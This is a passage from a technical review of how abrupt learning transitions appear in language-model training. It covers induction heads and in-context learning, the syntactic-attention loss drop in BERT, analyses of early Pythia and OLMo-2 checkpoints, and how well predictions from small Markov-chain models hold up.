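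Averaging can also hide sudden changes. A language model's loss combines many kinds of prediction, each of which may improve at a different time, so the total can fall smoothly even when some parts of it drop suddenly.

### The bump in language-model training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training in 2022 and found a sudden change in in-context learning, which they measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change.

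The training loss had only a small bump, where it fell more steeply than before or after. It had already been falling, so this was not the end of a plateau like those in Markov tasks. The losses on individual tokens changed more. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing the recurring name "Dursleys". But because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then, they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would.

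The timing alone does not show that induction heads caused the improvement. For the large models, the researchers had only 15 saved versions from all of training. They also point out that models might learn to combine layers at this stage, which would enable both induction heads and other useful circuits.

Olsson and colleagues therefore gave each head a trainable number that let it mix the key at each position with the key at the previous one. This "smeared key" does what the first layer would otherwise do, so an induction head no longer needs two layers. One-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. Like clamping the first layer, this change intervenes on how the circuit forms. Olsson and colleagues rate it as weak evidence for large models, where the change made less difference.

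Later work suggests that the conclusion depends on how in-context learning is measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) removed two kinds of attention head from three trained models. Removing induction heads did more damage to a score based on token losses, like the one Olsson and colleagues used. Performance on tasks with a few worked examples suffered more from the removal of function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task those examples demonstrate. Induction heads therefore do not fully explain in-context learning in the broader sense.

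### Syntax in BERT

A sharper drop occurred in BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from several random seeds, and the loss always fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some heads began to attend to words with a direct grammatical link to the current one, such as a verb's object. The model then became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

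The drop still appeared when the researchers used continuous measures instead of accuracy, and when they plotted progress against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps. The choice of measure or time axis is therefore unlikely to explain it.

To test whether syntactic attention matters, they added a loss term that rewarded or penalised it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the grammatical sentence.

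| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, the sudden gain in grammar did not occur. This is stronger evidence that the gain depends on syntactic attention than the order of events is, because the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammatical ability across random seeds. However, the penalty discourages attention to the words that are often most useful for a prediction, so it may also block other methods that need those words.

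Rewarding syntactic attention in BERT improved the loss early in training but made it worse later. Gopalani and Hu's network benefited from starting with its final attention pattern. The results may differ because that pattern completely solved a simple task, while BERT's heads must also serve other purposes.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another strategy. When they penalised syntactic attention, the loss dropped earlier, at about 6,000 steps. A brief penalty made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly, but a long one prevented its sudden rise even after they removed the penalty. The worst time to remove the penalty was during the early drop. The benefit of a brief penalty was no longer statistically significant after longer training.

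This competition resembles a result from Edelman and colleagues, who found that data suited to counting single tokens delay the model in learning to count pairs. In both cases an early solution seems to hinder a later one, but the BERT experiment does not show that the alternative strategy is a k-gram estimator.

### What the checkpoints of larger models contain

Researchers can use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to look for early stages in models that are too expensive to retrain. Gopalani and Hu used checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of openly available language models. They gave each model 100 science questions, let it generate eight tokens, and compared the hidden vectors. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. For OLMo-2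 with 7 billion parameters, it was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600.

Many of the early outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break, so these models went through a stage like the one in the moving-sum task. But a network that has learned only which tokens are common would produce the same repetition, and nobody intervened on attention in these models, so the checkpoints do not show that slow attention learning delayed their progress.

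Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, used gradients to predict what the weights contain at this stage. They study attention-only transformers with small starting weights, trained on all the data at once. For the first steps, they prove that each weight matrix is close to a known combination of statistics from the training text:

- the output matrix records which tokens tend to follow which;
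- the value matrices combine this with which tokens tend to occur earlier in the same text;
- the attention matrices record how well one token predicts what follows another.

The coefficients of these combinations grow at different rates. After many small steps, they are about t for the output matrix, t²/2 for the value matrices and t⁴/8 for the attention matrices, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. At t = 0.02, they are about 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. The output matrix learns first because it can use the current token immediately, while attention gets a useful gradient only after the output and value matrices have begun to form. Most of the small models whose parts train together learn in the same order.

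For the three-layer model in the paper's experiments, with 200 tokens per sequence and a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem applies for only about five training steps, but its predictions held for much longer. On a collection of simple children's stories, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a learning rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

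Im and colleagues then compared the theory with checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B up to step 512. The theorem does not apply to this model, because it has 24 layers and includes feedforward layers. Even so, the relations between tokens in its attention and hidden vectors closely matched the predictions early on, except for attention in the first layer. The match then weakened, beginning in the lower layers. Pythia processes about two million tokens per step, so the last checkpoint came after about one billion tokens, earlier than Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their own models. The test therefore supports the theory's account of how training starts but does not cover the later transition.

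Other studies tracked the models' predictions instead of their weights. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared the word probabilities of Pythia, GPT-2 and other models at many points in training. As training progressed, the probabilities resembled those of n-gram models with larger and larger n. Small transformers similarly move from single tokens to pairs and then to triples.

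However, these n-gram models count tokens in a large body of text, while the k-gram estimators in the Markov task count them in the current sequence. A language model can store in its weights that "York" often follows "New", so it needs no induction head to use that pattern. Both kinds of model progress from simple to complex statistics, but the language model's mechanism is closer to memorising one Markov chain than to estimating a new one from each sequence.

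Models can also learn a simple rule first when the task is to recall facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied questions such as which of two countries has the larger area. In controlled training, models went through three phases, including one in which they relied on how often each name occurs in text. The paper attributes this phase to the very uneven frequencies of names. It also looked for the same phases in four OLMo-2 models, using 26 checkpoints of each. The smaller models did not learn to compare areas reliably, so the paper tested the other comparisons only on the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

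### Markov-chain predictions in language models

Several predictions from small models now have at least a partial test in language models.

| Prediction | Result in language models | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In-context matching needs two layers | one-layer models acquired it only with smeared keys | intervention on the architecture |
| Supplying the previous token's identity brings the transition forward | smeared keys did this in deeper models | intervention on the architecture |
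| The output learns before attention | early Pythia weights fit a theory with this order | indirect observation |
| Simpler statistics come first | predictions resembled n-grams of increasing length | observation, but of counts from the whole corpus |
| The loss is flat before induction heads form | the total loss was already falling | observation, against the prediction |
| Longer contexts delay induction heads | shorter contexts delayed them | controlled training, against the prediction |

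The prediction in the last row is the quadratic law from *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, and the result is from *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. The section on plateau length gives a likely reason they differ.

Intervening on the training data is another way to test the theory. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which changing how much particular tokens counted in training could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter language model. This agrees with the small-model finding that data control the timing, but it does not show that the delay comes from a unigram or bigram solution already present in the network.

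None of these experiments measured a language model's gradient at weights that implement a k-gram estimator, so the near-stationary points of Varre and colleagues have not been tested directly at this scale. It would be easier to check whether the falling total loss hides a plateau, by measuring the loss only on tokens that an induction head could predict but that could not be predicted from corpus frequencies, such as the second half of a rare name that has already appeared in the text.

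This would require closely spaced checkpoints. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) trained several GPT-2 models and saved 30 checkpoints of each in the first 10 billion tokens, including one every half billion tokens in the later part. If these models form induction heads at about the same time as those of Olsson and colleagues, the six checkpoints between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens should be enough to distinguish a plateau followed by a drop from a steady decline.
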